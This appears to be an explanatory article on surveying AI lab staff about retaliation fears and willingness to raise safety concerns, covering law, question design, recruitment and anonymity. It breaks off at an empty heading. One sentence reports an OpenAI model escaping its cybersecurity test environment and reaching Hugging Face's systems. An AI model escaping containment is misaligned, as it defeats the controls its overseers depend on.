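# Surveys of AI lab employees on fear of retaliation and willingness to raise safety concerns

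## What these surveys ask, and who has run them

Researchers have used polls and interviews to ask employees of frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, whether they could raise a safety concern without retaliation. Retaliation is harm an employer does to an employee for raising a concern, ranging from dismissal to denial of a promotion. The field is new and small, and much of the work so far comes from one advocacy group, the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI). This work relies on volunteers because no outsider has a list of lab staff from which to draw a random sample.

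Staff are worth asking because they see test results, near misses and arguments over release dates that stay inside the company unless someone discloses them. Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025), in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*, write that outsiders struggle to follow AI development because the models are opaque, their abilities change quickly, and government agencies employ few people with the technical skill to examine them. They also cite research in which insiders' reports sped up the detection and correction of problems more than external monitoring did. In July 2026 an OpenAI model under cybersecurity evaluation broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, imagine an employee who had spotted that risk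 beforehand. Hardly anyone outside the company could have warned of it.

An anonymous survey can also tell employees that colleagues share their concerns before anyone has to speak up. At the aircraft maker Boeing, ten more employees went public with their concerns after the death of the whistleblower Joshua Dean. Wilson and colleagues write that each had seen hazards, but they did not know of one another, so none could describe the whole problem.

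Several things could keep a lab employee quiet. One is money, because lab staff often hold much of their wealth as equity in their employer. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, put nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, which would have barred him from criticising the company. OpenAI backed down under press coverage and has since dropped the policy. Confidentiality terms bind even employees who have no quarrel with the company. In a survey quoted by Wilson and colleagues, one employee said they understood that going to the government would have breached agreements they had already signed. Job prospects are another concern, since few companies train frontier models and a specialist who leaves one on bad terms will probably have to apply to its rivals. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody who is dismissed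 after speaking up can show it was retaliation when the company gives another reason. Lawyers and campaigners call the resulting silence a chilling effect.

Legal protection is weak, chiefly because most of it covers people who report illegal acts, and building a dangerous model may break no law. Wilson and colleagues note that the United States has industry-specific whistleblower statutes for aviation, nuclear power and mining but none for AI. AI staff can use securities law to report fraud on investors, but by that logic employees of a company that had made no safety promises would have nothing to report. Forty-four states restrict dismissals that violate public policy, but courts there have required employees to point to a specific statute. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, protects some safety disclosures. Sayidali and colleagues object that it does so only where the danger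 exceeds 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage, and Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed the group of people who qualify. The main federal proposal is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties. It would cover current and former employees and contractors, and Luskin, in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, notes that they would not have to prove that anyone had broken a law. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, and in late September Grassley tried to pass the act by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single objection can block. The act was pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress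 Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Congress was still negotiating the defence bill on 1 December, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress sits in January 2027 lapses.

### The four things that researchers measure

Questions about raising concerns fall into four groups: whether staff know the internal channels, how much retaliation they expect, whether they trust leadership to act, and whether they would speak up.

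An internal channel is a route that the employer provides for raising concerns, such as a manager, the legal department, a hotline or the board. Asking employees about it gives different information from asking the company, because a company can have a policy that its engineers have never heard of. This is presumably more likely where the document is hard to find. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, sent companies a questionnaire asking whether they had a whistleblowing policy that covered staff working on frontier AI. OpenAI supplied a link to a public document, xAI replied that it had a policy but kept it private because it applied only to its own employees, and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI preferred not to answer. AIWI's campaign post *Call on AI Companies* (2025) reported that five of six leading companies did not publish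 their policies, with OpenAI the exception. Some companies have published theirs since then, and OpenAI (2026) issued a revised version of its own in January.

Perceived reprisal risk is how likely an employee thinks retaliation is. Researchers ask about this belief because people act on it and because nobody outside the company can observe the true risk. The answers depend heavily on which harms the question names. One respondent quoted by Wilson and colleagues expected "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal, so a poll that asked only about dismissal would have counted that person as unafraid. A right to legal redress does not necessarily lower the perceived risk by much. Aviation workers have had a dedicated whistleblower law for years, yet when the Boeing whistleblower John Barnett complained of retaliation, the federal investigation took nearly four years, and three more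 passed before he gave his deposition.

Trust that leadership will act is about whether speaking up is useful, which is separate from whether it is risky. An employee may believe that managers would never punish anyone for raising a concern, but also that they have already settled the launch date. Another respondent in the same survey thought that anonymous disclosure to journalists might work best for urgent and serious concerns, but would have preferred a more structured route if one had existed. That is a judgement about what gets results, and a question about fear would not have elicited it.

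A survey question about willingness to raise concerns should specify who would receive them. Whistleblowing is the reporting of wrongdoing or danger seen at work, and Wilson and colleagues classify it by whether the report goes to the employer, a government body, or the public, usually through the press. Many people who would readily go to a manager would never contact a reporter, so "would you raise a concern?" combines very different acts. The question also asks respondents to predict their own behaviour, and those who have never had a serious concern have no experience to base a prediction on. It therefore matters which group a percentage describes. "Thirty per cent stayed silent" is a mild finding if it refers to all staff, most of whom had nothing to report, and an alarming one if it refers only to those who had seen something dangerous.

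The same person can score well on some of these four measures and badly on others. For example, an engineer who tests models before release might find that one gives more help with cyberattacks than the company has said publicly. She knows about the hotline and expects no punishment, but she says nothing because two colleagues raised a similar point earlier and the model still shipped on schedule. In a survey that covered only retaliation, her answers would count in the company's favor. Kokotajlo, by contrast, expected serious consequences and went ahead anyway. Fear therefore can't be used to measure silence, or silence to measure fear, and a company could reduce fear without reducing silence much.

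Separate percentages for each survey question don't show how many employees gave favorable answers to all of them. Suppose 100 employees answer a poll (the numbers are invented), of whom 80 know of a channel for raising concerns, 70 expect no reprisal and 60 trust leadership to act. At most 60 hold all three views, and so have no obvious reason to keep quiet, if everyone who trusts leadership also knows of a channel and expects no reprisal. But 20 don't know of a channel, 30 fear reprisal and 40 lack trust in leadership. If these are all different people, only 10 employees hold all three views. Telling which result is right requires a table showing how each person's answers combine.

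### How many people there are to ask

AIWI opened its current survey to any employee of six labs: Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The number of eligible employees is hard to count. OpenAI and Anthropic are companies in their own right, so nearly all their employees work for a frontier lab, including sales staff and recruiters who may never see a safety test. The AI groups at Google, Meta and Microsoft are part of far larger firms. The parent companies' annual reports give headcounts of tens of thousands at Meta and well over 100,000 at Alphabet and Microsoft, but most of those employees have nothing to do with frontier models, so a response rate based on these totals would be meaninglessly small.

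If we assume a population of roughly 10,000 people across the six labs, 100 respondents are 1% of it and 20 are 0.2%. The 10,000 figure is an assumption about scale, not a count. The true population is probably larger if it includes every employee, and much smaller if it includes only those who run evaluations or handle incidents, who have the most to report.

It is also unclear whom these surveys should cover. Wilson and colleagues want legal protection to extend to contractors, subcontractors, unpaid advisers and interns, some of whom work close to the models, whereas AIWI refers only to employees in its invitation. Former staff are easier to reach and freer to talk, but they describe the company as it was when they left, and some left because of the problem being studied.

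### The efforts so far

The Information reports that AIWI was founded in Berlin to research and campaign for whistleblower protection at AI companies and to support individual whistleblowers. It ran the 2025 survey quoted above under its former name, OAISIS. It has also interviewed insiders and collected case histories. The table gives the form and size of each effort, with the Future of Life Institute's questionnaire for contrast.

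| Date | Who ran it | Form | Number of people, and whether published |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | OAISIS, now AIWI; quoted by Wilson and colleagues | Anonymous survey of AI employees | No number given with the quotations; fuller analysis promised for later |
| 2025 | AIWI, in *Call on AI Companies* | Interviews with current and former lab insiders | No number given beside the claims |
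| July 2025 | Future of Life Institute | Questionnaire to companies | Company replies, published; no employees took part |
| Undated | AIWI | Anonymous survey of staff at six labs | Report still to come |
| Undated | AIWI | Case histories of people who spoke up | 6 named and 16 anonymous cases, published |

This group also includes an October 2026 poll, whose figures are given later. Unlike the other sources, the case histories cover only people who spoke up, so they can't show how many colleagues chose not to.

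AIWI accounts for many of the rows, which is a weakness because it wants stronger protection for whistleblowers, and people who answer its invitations may well share that aim. Few others have run such surveys, however, and companies have sometimes made it difficult. During AIWI's 2025 campaign for published policies, one AI company, which AIWI has not named, sent it a cease-and-desist letter. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, the letter followed a campaign in which AIWI asked the company's employees whether they supported internal whistleblowing channels.

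## Wording the questions

A survey organiser who overcomes such obstacles can still publish a misleading figure, because the wording of a question determines what the percentage means.

### "Would you report it?" and "did you report it?"

Every employee can answer a hypothetical question such as "would you report a serious danger?". In *On the Appropriatness of Research Design*, a review of methods for studying whistleblowing, Bjørkelo and Bye add that such questions are less sensitive, and that researchers can vary the imagined case to see which details change the answers. A question about a past event has the advantage that the event really happened, but only people who have seen a problem can answer it, so a survey needs many respondents to find enough of them.

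Surveys usually ask about past events using a method from the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB), a US agency that protects federal employees from improper treatment at work and has surveyed them since the 1980s. Respondents first say whether, in the past 12 months, they saw or had direct evidence of any of 18 kinds of wrongdoing. They then pick the most serious case and say whether they reported it to someone who could act. This separates people who saw nothing, people who reported what they saw, and people who kept quiet. Other researchers define whistleblowing and ask respondents whether they would call themselves whistleblowers, but then they can't tell whether someone who answers no saw nothing or stayed silent. An engineer at a lab who took a worry to her manager might also answer no because she doesn't think of that as whistleblowing.

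People's predictions about whether they would report wrongdoing are a doubtful guide to whether they do. Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran (2005), in *Whistleblowing in Organizations*, pooled 26 samples covering 18,781 people and found that the factors linked to intending to report differed from those linked to reporting. Only two of the studies had measured both, and the average correlation between them was 0.05. Bjørkelo and Bye think this figure understates the link. In one of the two studies, on theft in fast-food restaurants, researchers asked about future intentions and the past year's reporting in the same questionnaire, so a worker who had reported a colleague and suffered for it could truthfully answer that she had reported and never would again. When Bjørkelo and Bye searched the literature in 2012, they found no study that had recorded people's intentions first and then tracked who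 reported.

Oelrich's *Intention without action* (2021) compared imagined with actual reporting among 1,416 employees of private companies in China, Germany and Russia. Oelrich asked whether they had ever suspected a significant economic crime, such as fraud, at their current company. Nearly one in five had, and they said whether they had reported it. The others imagined such a case and rated how likely they would be to report it, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). To put both groups on one scale, Oelrich scored an actual report as 5 and actual silence as 1. The average was 3.35 for the 935 people who imagined the choice and 2.70 for the 233 who had faced it. A score of 2.70 means that about 42% of the 233 had reported. If the scale runs evenly from 0 to 100%, 3.35 is equivalent to about a 59% chance of reporting.

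Employees may also underrate how much fear will affect them. Each extra point on Oelrich's five-point fear scale was associated with a 0.32-point drop in reporting among people who had faced a real case and a 0.08-point drop among those who imagined one. Some of that difference probably comes from the scoring, because a real case could only score 1 or 5. When he used a model designed for yes-or-no answers and kept only the imagined answers at either end of the scale, the effects were −0.40 and −0.35, too close to tell apart. *Bridging the Chasm Between Intentions and Behaviors* (2021) suggests that the gap arises because people are in a different state of mind when they form an intention than when they have to act on it.

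Answers about fear also depend on what respondents have experienced. Bjørkelo and Bye describe a 1984 study of US federal employees in which people who had reported wrongdoing outside the organisation expected the most retaliation. Those who had seen wrongdoing and kept quiet came next, then those who had reported it internally, and those who had seen nothing expected the least. A lab survey that averages across all staff would therefore probably understate the fear among employees with something to report. The study can't show how frightened the silent employees were when they decided not to report, because researchers asked them afterwards.

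### Which harm, and to whom

The question "Do you fear retaliation?" leaves each respondent to decide what retaliation is. The MSPB's *Blowing the Whistle in the Federal Government* (1984) reports that some federal employees it surveyed in 1980 said they had suffered for reporting wrongdoing but would not call it a reprisal. They described a "negative experience", such as having co-workers unhappy with them. Lab staff may likewise not call it retaliation when a company moves someone who complained to another team, a form of retaliation that AIWI's *Call on AI Companies* describes.

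The harms that matter most at a lab are dismissal, loss of equity, blacklisting by other companies and being sidelined at work. Researchers should ask about each one separately because the remedies differ. A company can promise in writing never to touch vested equity, but it can't stop its rivals from refusing to hire someone. Researchers should also report the results separately. More people will tick at least one item on a long list than will say yes to a single general question, so a surveyor could raise the combined figure just by lengthening the list.

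Oelrich's "fear of retaliation" scale averages the answers to three questions: whether respondents feared negative consequences on the job, whether they feared that nobody would investigate the case thoroughly, and whether they doubted that the company would keep their identity confidential. He could combine them because people tended to answer all three alike. But the question about the investigation concerns whether reporting is useful, so his results for fear of retaliation partly reflect distrust.

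Researchers can also ask about other people. In one study of accountants that Bjørkelo and Bye cite, participants read a scenario and judged whether the person in it would blow the whistle. This may bring out doubts that people won't admit to having themselves, but lab employees can only guess what colleagues fear, and they may all be guessing from the same well-known dismissal. It is better to ask what respondents have seen. In the MSPB's *2021 Merit Principles Survey*, federal staff said whether, in the past two years, an official in their work unit had taken or threatened a personnel action against an employee for disclosing wrongdoing. Another item concerned officials who had asked an employee to sign a non-disclosure agreement that limited whistleblowing, and a lab survey could use it almost unchanged. These answers measure how widely staff know of reprisals, not how many there were,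 because nine people in a team of ten can truthfully report seeing a manager punish the tenth.

### One idea at a time, and an answer for everyone

Answers to a question that combines several ideas are hard to interpret. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports an October 2026 poll that asked AI workers, in one question, whether they had stayed quiet in a meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because speaking felt professionally risky. Someone who answered no might have had no concern, spoken up, or kept quiet out of boredom. Someone who answered yes might have worried that a chatbot gets dates wrong or that it could help someone build a weapon. The MSPB's sequence avoids this problem by asking what people saw before asking what they did.

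Respondents also need a way to say that a question does not apply to them or that they don't know the answer. Without one, some people will skip the question and others will pick the middle of the scale, which makes them look like they have a moderate opinion. CREDITS's *Psychological Safety* (2023), a handout for research teams, has this problem because it offers "Neutral or Don't Know" as a single answer. A new hire who has never seen anyone raise a concern would tick the same box as a veteran who has seen it go well and badly equally often.

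Many respondents will want the "not sure" option. Roughly half of the respondents to AIWI's earlier survey of lab insiders doubted their ability to tell whether something they had observed was a serious cause for concern, according to *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast with AIWI's founder, Karl Koch. These people can't give a confident yes or no when asked whether they have had a serious concern. Every question in AIWI's current survey is optional, which protects respondents but means that the number of people answering can change from one question to the next. AIWI will have to publish that number for every question.

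### What the percentage is a share of

Suppose a lab has 100 staff, of whom 40 have had a serious concern (the numbers are invented). Of those 40, 24 raised it, 10 kept quiet because they were afraid, and 6 kept quiet for other reasons, such as thinking that nothing would change. The share "silenced by fear" is then 10% of all staff, 25% of those who had a concern, or 62.5% of those who kept quiet, depending on the denominator.

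| Denominator | Calculation | Share silenced by fear |
|---|---|---|
| All staff | 10 of 100 | 10% |
| Staff who had a serious concern | 10 of 40 | 25% |
| Staff who had a serious concern and stayed silent | 10 of 16 | 62.5% |

All three figures are correct, so a journalist or a company spokesperson could quote whichever suits the story. For judging how well a lab hears about danger, 25% is the most useful, because it describes the people who had a concern to raise. The 62.5% figure can rise even when fewer people stay silent. If the 6 people who kept quiet for other reasons all speak up the following year and nothing else changes, the share of silent staff who blame fear rises from 62.5% to 100%, although the same number of people keep quiet out of fear. The other two percentages stay the same.

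Uncertainty about what counts as serious can also change the figures. Suppose that 15 of the 60 staff counted as having no serious concern were unsure whether their concern was serious, and that the form offered only yes and no. If all 15 chose yes and none of them had kept quiet from fear, the 25% would fall to 18% (10 of 55).

Rates of actual retaliation have yet another denominator. The MSPB found in 1980 that one in five "identified reporters", people whose identity was known when they reported wrongdoing, had suffered or been threatened with reprisal. If that rate held for the 24 people who spoke up at the invented lab, about five would have suffered or been threatened with reprisal. That is 5% of all staff, and it doesn't include anyone who stayed quiet out of fear.

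### Questions that other surveyors have tested

Researchers can compare lab employees' answers with those of other workers if they copy an established survey question word for word. The closest match is in the Federal Employee Viewpoint Survey, which the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) runs among government staff. The item reads, "I can disclose a suspected violation of any law ...", and has five possible answers, from strongly agree to strongly disagree. OPM listed it as item 17 in 2014, and it appears as item 8, with the same wording, in the results from DCAA (2020), a defence audit agency.

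OPM's *2014 Annual Employee Survey Results* (2014), which cover its own staff, also show why a "do not know" answer matters. OPM based its percentages for this item on 3,347 answers and left out 226, probably from people who chose "do not know". For each of the previous four items, it left out between 8 and 78. Counting the 226 would have lowered the share who agreed by about four percentage points.

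For lab staff, the item covers only breaches of law, rule or regulation, which is the same gap found in most whistleblower law. An employee who is willing to report fraud, but not a model release that is legal but that she thinks is dangerous, would agree with the statement. The item also doesn't specify who receives the disclosure or what form the reprisal takes. Because agreement is the favourable answer, respondents who tend to agree with any statement make the employer look better.

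The best-known academic alternative measures team psychological safety, which *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (Edmondson, 1999) defines as a shared belief that a team is safe for taking interpersonal risks, such as admitting an error. Edmondson's scale has seven statements, including "Members of this team are able to bring up problems and tough issues" and "If you make a mistake in this team, it is often held against you." In the version in *Team Psychological Safety (TPS-7)* (NovoPsych, 2025), respondents rate each statement from "very inaccurate" to "very accurate". Scoring is reversed for the statement about mistakes, so a higher score always means a safer team. Because the scale mixes favourable and unfavourable statements, respondents who habitually agree inflate an employer's score less.

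Edmondson developed the scale at an office furniture manufacturer, partly from employees' remarks in interviews. According to Psych Safety's *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, a summary of her paper, 427 members of 51 teams completed the survey. Answers to the seven statements were highly consistent with one another (a reliability of 0.82 out of a maximum of 1), and members of the same team answered alike often enough for Edmondson to treat the score as a property of the team. A survey of anonymous volunteers at six labs can't produce team scores, because the researchers don't know who works with whom.

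The two instruments also detect different problems. An evaluation team might be open and friendly with each other, and score well on Edmondson's scale, but expect executives to punish anyone who tried to stop a launch. The federal item would be more likely to detect that fear, but it would miss a team that mocks people who raise problems if its members don't consider mockery a reprisal. Neither instrument covers whether leadership would act on a concern. That is a large omission, because a later MSPB report, *Blowing The Whistle*, found that federal employees cared more about whether their agency would act on a report than about negative consequences for themselves. *Caught Between Conscience and Career*, from POGO, a group that investigates the US government, likewise names fear and futility as the main reasons employees stay silent.

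### A model set of questions

Psych Safety advises that five statements about speaking up are more useful than twenty that cover everything shallowly. The eight questions below cover all four things researchers measure and should take about five minutes, like the core of AIWI's survey. The top of the form needs to define a "serious" concern, for example as one that the respondent thought should change or delay something the company was doing.

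| | Question | Answers offered | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | In the past 12 months, have you had a serious concern about the safety of your employer's AI models or practices? | Yes; no; not sure | Who had something to raise |
| 2 | If yes or not sure: which of these did you tell about the most serious one? | Manager; another internal channel; government body; journalist or the public; none of these | Speaking up |
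| 3 | If none of these: what was your main reason? | Feared consequences for myself; thought nothing would change; did not know whom to tell; someone else had raised it; other | Reason for silence |
| 4 | Apart from your manager, does your employer provide a channel for such concerns? | Yes, and I know how to use it; yes, but I don't know how; no; not sure | Knowledge of channels |
| 5 | The federal item on disclosing a violation, word for word | Strongly agree to strongly disagree; do not know | Perceived reprisal risk, for comparison with other workers |
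| 6 | If you objected internally to a release that was legal but dangerous, how likely is each of these: dismissal, loss of equity, blacklisting by other labs, being sidelined? | For each: very unlikely to very likely; not sure; does not apply | Perceived reprisal risk |
| 7 | If your objection was sound, how likely is it that leadership would change or delay the release? | Very unlikely to very likely; not sure | Trust in leadership |
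| 8 | How likely would you be to raise such an objection with your manager, another internal channel, a government body or a journalist? | For each: very unlikely to very likely; not sure | Willingness to speak up |

Questions about the past come first because a list of possible punishments could affect how people remember their reasons for keeping quiet. Question 3 allows only one reason, so the shares add up to 100%. Questions 1 to 3 supply all three denominators in the invented example, so if the surveyor publishes the raw counts, readers can work out whichever percentage they want. Comparing questions 2 and 8 shows whether people who kept quiet last time now say they would speak up.

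Lab staff will read some phrases differently from the person who wrote them, even in a careful draft. Oelrich tested his questionnaire on 25 people in each country and made small changes before the main survey. Someone surveying labs could test a draft on a few former employees, asking each to explain in their own words what they took "serious concern" and "sidelined" to mean.

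## Reaching lab employees without exposing them

A survey organiser without a staff list can't identify everyone to invite, and has to decide whether to believe respondents who say they work at a lab. The stronger the proof that a respondent works at a lab, the easier it is to trace the answers back to that person. A work email address is close to conclusive proof, but it usually contains the employee's name. An open web link better protects respondents' identities, but people who have never worked in AI can also answer.

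Staff also have a recent reason to avoid outsiders. At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", which all three dispute. One of them, Mikita Balesni, says someone told him that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations" (Koch, 2026, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a commentary written with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah). AIWI is itself a third-party safety organisation. Neither side claims that a questionnaire played any part in the dismissals, but employees can't be sure what contact with outsiders OpenAI allows.

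### Ways of finding respondents

| Route | Whom it reaches | Whom it misses or frightens off | Proof of working at a lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal contacts | People the organiser already knows | Staff with no link to the organiser; people who don't want an acquaintance to read their answers | Strong |
| Referral chain | Friends and colleagues of the first respondents | Staff outside those circles | Moderate |
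| Open call | Readers of a forum or newsletter | Staff who don't read it | None |
| Work-email check | Any employee willing to use the address | People who think their employer reads their email | Strong |
| Paid online panel | People who answer surveys for money | Nearly all lab staff | Weak |
| Survey run by the employer | Everyone on the payroll | People who distrust the employer | Complete |

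Personal contacts work best for an organisation that insiders already trust. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, persuaded 111 national security practitioners and policymakers, many of them serving in government, to answer seventy questions about AI. In its report, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, a member of the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts about the future, says that institute had found this group very difficult to reach. But an organiser who surveys a dozen friends at one lab could probably recognise several of them from their answers, even without names.

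A referral chain extends those contacts by asking each respondent to pass the invitation on. Lab staff already have networks that could spread it. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic over the dangers of AI. The Irish Times' *Gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that employees at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google then gathered in office messaging channels, encrypted chats and private dinners to raise awareness of the risks. A survey link posted in one of those chats could reach dozens of engineers in an evening. But the people in these groups came together because they were worried, and a recruiter or salesperson at the same company might never see the link.

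Where people share the survey link also affects their safety, because an employer can search its own messaging system. According to AIWI, OpenAI's security team built a custom version of ChatGPT in early 2026 with access to internal Slack messages, email and documents, and used it to compare news stories containing leaks with internal communications and identify employees who had access to the leaked information. AIWI took this from public sources and did not ask OpenAI to corroborate it. If this is right, a survey invitation posted in Slack would be easy to find, along with the names of everyone who reacted to it.

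An open call avoids that risk because the organiser publishes the link. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Research request prestige tax quantifying epistemic silence* asked junior researchers and interns at AI safety organisations to take a four-minute survey on whether rank keeps people quiet. Respondents don't have to tell a colleague that they took part, but anyone who reads the forum can claim to be an intern.

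Blind, an app where employees discuss their companies anonymously, verifies where people work by sending a code to their work email address. The message stays in the employer's mail system. This does little harm in Blind's case because many tech workers use the app to compare salaries, but an employer would learn much more from a code sent by a survey about whistleblowing.

Organisers can at least keep email addresses separate from answers by having one body check the address and issue a code, and another run the survey and accept any valid code. The two bodies could still identify people by comparing their records, but a blind signature prevents this. The employee's device generates a random number and disguises it. The first body confirms the email address and digitally signs the disguised number. The device then removes the disguise, leaving a valid signature on a number the first body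 has never seen. The survey accepts each signed number once, and neither body can tell whose it was. This protects the answers, but the employer's mail system still shows that someone asked to take part.

Paid panels, whose members answer surveys for money, could include far more impostors than lab employees. Suppose, using the earlier rough figure, that there are 10,000 lab employees and all of them live in the United States, where about 160 million people have jobs. If they joined panels as readily as other workers, a panel of 100,000 people would include about six of them. If just 1% of the other members falsely claimed to work at a lab to qualify for payment, they would outnumber the real employees by about 160 to one. Well-paid engineers are presumably less likely than most people to take surveys for a few dollars, which would make the ratio worse.

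The company has a complete staff list, so it could survey everyone or a random sample without letting impostors in. But it would also control the results. AIWI's newsletter *INSIDE AI #13* cites internal documents showing that Meta's generative AI group had some of the lowest employee satisfaction scores in the company, with staff complaining of burnout and internal conflict. Outsiders know this only because reporters saw the documents. An employer can also look closely at who wrote what. A guide in The Information that promotes Google's Gemini suggests that human resources teams use the model to find common themes in a single department's written comments, but in a department of eight, a theme may reflect only one person's opinion.

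An outside evaluator working inside the company might be able to survey a random sample from the staff directory and keep the answers from the company. Koch and his co-authors recall that in September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called giving independent evaluators "employee-like access" a great idea. Some staff might be wary of this route too, since Tomek Korbak, another of the three dismissed researchers, had been a point of contact for an evaluator investigating the Hugging Face incident.

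### The AIWI and Coventry University survey

AIWI has tried to manage these risks in its current survey of staff at six labs. It developed the survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved the structure and questions. The core survey takes five minutes and an optional extension takes ten. The questions cover what concerns people might raise, what stops them, how concerns are evaluated and which channels exist for disclosing them. Respondents can skip the question about which company they work for.

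AIWI hosts the survey on LimeSurvey and says that it doesn't track IP addresses. It stores any contact details separately from people's answers. It also asks anyone on a work device or an insecure network to switch to a personal device by scanning a code. This is probably the most useful precaution, because encryption protects answers on their way to the server but can't hide them from monitoring software that an employer has installed on a work laptop.

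People who would rather talk can book an interview over an encrypted video service, and AIWI suggests booking with an email alias. One option it suggests, Apple's Hide My Email, creates a random address that reveals nothing about its owner. For Google accounts, AIWI suggests adding "+survey" to the existing username. This helps the user filter incoming mail but still gives AIWI the original username, which may be the person's full name.

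AIWI also promises not to compare or rank companies, so an employee who wants to protect or punish her company has less reason to distort her answers. But the report won't show whether fear is concentrated at one lab, which a regulator or job applicant would probably want to know.

Coventry's ethics approval gives respondents some assurance from outside AIWI, but the university isn't wholly separate from the group. Dimitrios Kafteranis, an academic there, is a partner in AIWI's campaign for published whistleblowing policies. AIWI does not say on the survey page who at Coventry worked on the project. An ethics board mainly judges whether a study treats its participants properly, not whether its sample is representative.

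AIWI uses four checks to confirm that respondents work at a lab. One is what it calls "verified entry points". Because it recruits in specific ways, the route by which a person arrives gives it a first indication of who they are and where they work. AIWI doesn't explain the mechanism, but the obvious method is to give each route its own link. Each link would have to go to many people to keep respondents anonymous, because a link sent to one person identifies that person whatever else the survey software records.

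AIWI also asks trivial questions that only someone inside these companies could answer. The answers can't be on the internet, where an impostor could find them, and must be minor enough that giving them breaks no confidentiality agreement. AIWI has to know the answers itself, presumably from current or former staff. If an answer differs between labs, it can reveal the employer of someone who chose not to name it.

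After the survey closes, AIWI also checks for conflicting answers and removes those that suggest bad faith. Genuine respondents contradict themselves too, especially on a subject that frightens them. AIWI's campaigning also gives it an interest in which answers are kept, so the clean-up would be more convincing if AIWI set its removal rules before looking at any responses.

The remaining check conflicts with AIWI's promises. Near the top of the survey page, AIWI advertises "no metadata collection", but further down it writes "We monitor metadata on survey completion and inconsistent navigation patterns". This metadata describes how someone answers, such as when they started, how long they took and whether they jumped back and forth. The two statements can't both be literally true, but AIWI probably means that it records how people move through the form and nothing that points to a device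 or a person. This is possible because LimeSurvey has separate settings for storing IP addresses, dates and the time spent on questions.

Clock times can identify people. Suppose the survey records when each person finishes, and an employer's network log shows that one laptop opened the survey page at 14:02 on a Tuesday. Anyone with both records could match that laptop to a response submitted at 14:09. Storing only the duration, seven minutes, would make the match far harder and would still reveal a script that finished in twenty seconds. AIWI could clear this up by listing exactly what it stores and when it deletes it. Many of the people it is inviting build software, and they are likely to notice the contradiction.

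Strict privacy also makes the data less reliable. Survey companies often use cookies or IP addresses to stop one person from answering several times. Without them, AIWI has little to stop an angry employee from submitting the form five times with slightly different details.

In late July 2026, the five newest entries in AIWI's *Publications* did not include a report on this survey, and web and news searches on 4 December 2026 found no published results. The percentages already circulating come from AIWI's smaller 2025 work.

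### How harmless answers identify someone

An employer can identify a respondent from a few personal details, even without a name or an IP address. Suppose a report quotes a woman on a particular 60-person team who has been at the company for two to four years (the numbers here are invented). If the survey has four tenure bands and the team is spread evenly across them, 15 people are in her band. If 20% of those 15 are women, 3 people fit the description. Her manager may well remember which of the three complained about a release last spring.

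Each detail looks safe on its own, since tenure alone leaves 15 candidates and gender alone leaves 12. People with unusual profiles are easier to identify than the average suggests. If the company hired most of its women recently, the longest tenure band might include only one woman. AIWI's 2026 guide to whistleblowing law recommends protecting non-citizen employees from retaliation through their visas, so a surveyor has good reason to ask who is on one, but adding that answer to the example would probably leave one candidate or none.

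Broad categories are much safer. Suppose a survey of all 10,000 employees asks for lab (six options), tenure (four), gender (two) and type of job (five). That makes 240 possible combinations, with an average of about 42 employees in each. If 100 people respond and are spread at random, about 66 of them will be the only respondent with their combination, but each will still share it with about 41 colleagues who didn't respond. The risk of identification grows quickly when the survey asks for a team instead of a type of job.

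Surveyors limit the risk of exposing respondents by setting a minimum cell size. They publish no figure for any group, such as women at one lab, with fewer than a set number of respondents, often five or ten. They also have to withhold figures that would let readers work out the missing one. Suppose 12 men and 3 women respond from one lab, and the report leaves out the women's result but says that 6 of all 15 respondents and 4 of the 12 men feared dismissal. Readers can subtract to find that 2 of the 3 women did, so the surveyor has to withhold the men's figure as well. Running totals can reveal a person's answers in the same way if only one person responds between two updates.

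Even a large cell can expose people when everyone in it gives the same answer. If all 12 respondents from a lab say they have hidden a serious concern, an employer who finds out who took part also knows how each of them answered.

Minimum cell sizes limit what a small survey can publish. With 20 respondents and a minimum of ten per lab, at most two of the six labs could have their own figures, so AIWI might have to pool its results even without its promise to avoid comparisons.

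These rules protect respondents from readers of the report, but not from anyone who obtains the raw answers. AIWI says that OpenAI has subpoenaed non-profits that criticised it. AIWI could not hand over details it had never collected, so the safest course is to ask for less. In the 60-person team example, using two tenure bands instead of four would raise the number of matching employees from 3 to 6.

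Written comments are harder to protect because an employee may have used the same phrase in an internal message. AIWI describes a tool at OpenAI that compared news stories with internal communications, and a security team could do the same with survey quotations. Organisers can paraphrase comments before publishing them, or ask respondents not to describe incidents that few people know about. Respondents could also have a chatbot rewrite their comments, but their answers may then look fake.

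### Fake and AI-written answers

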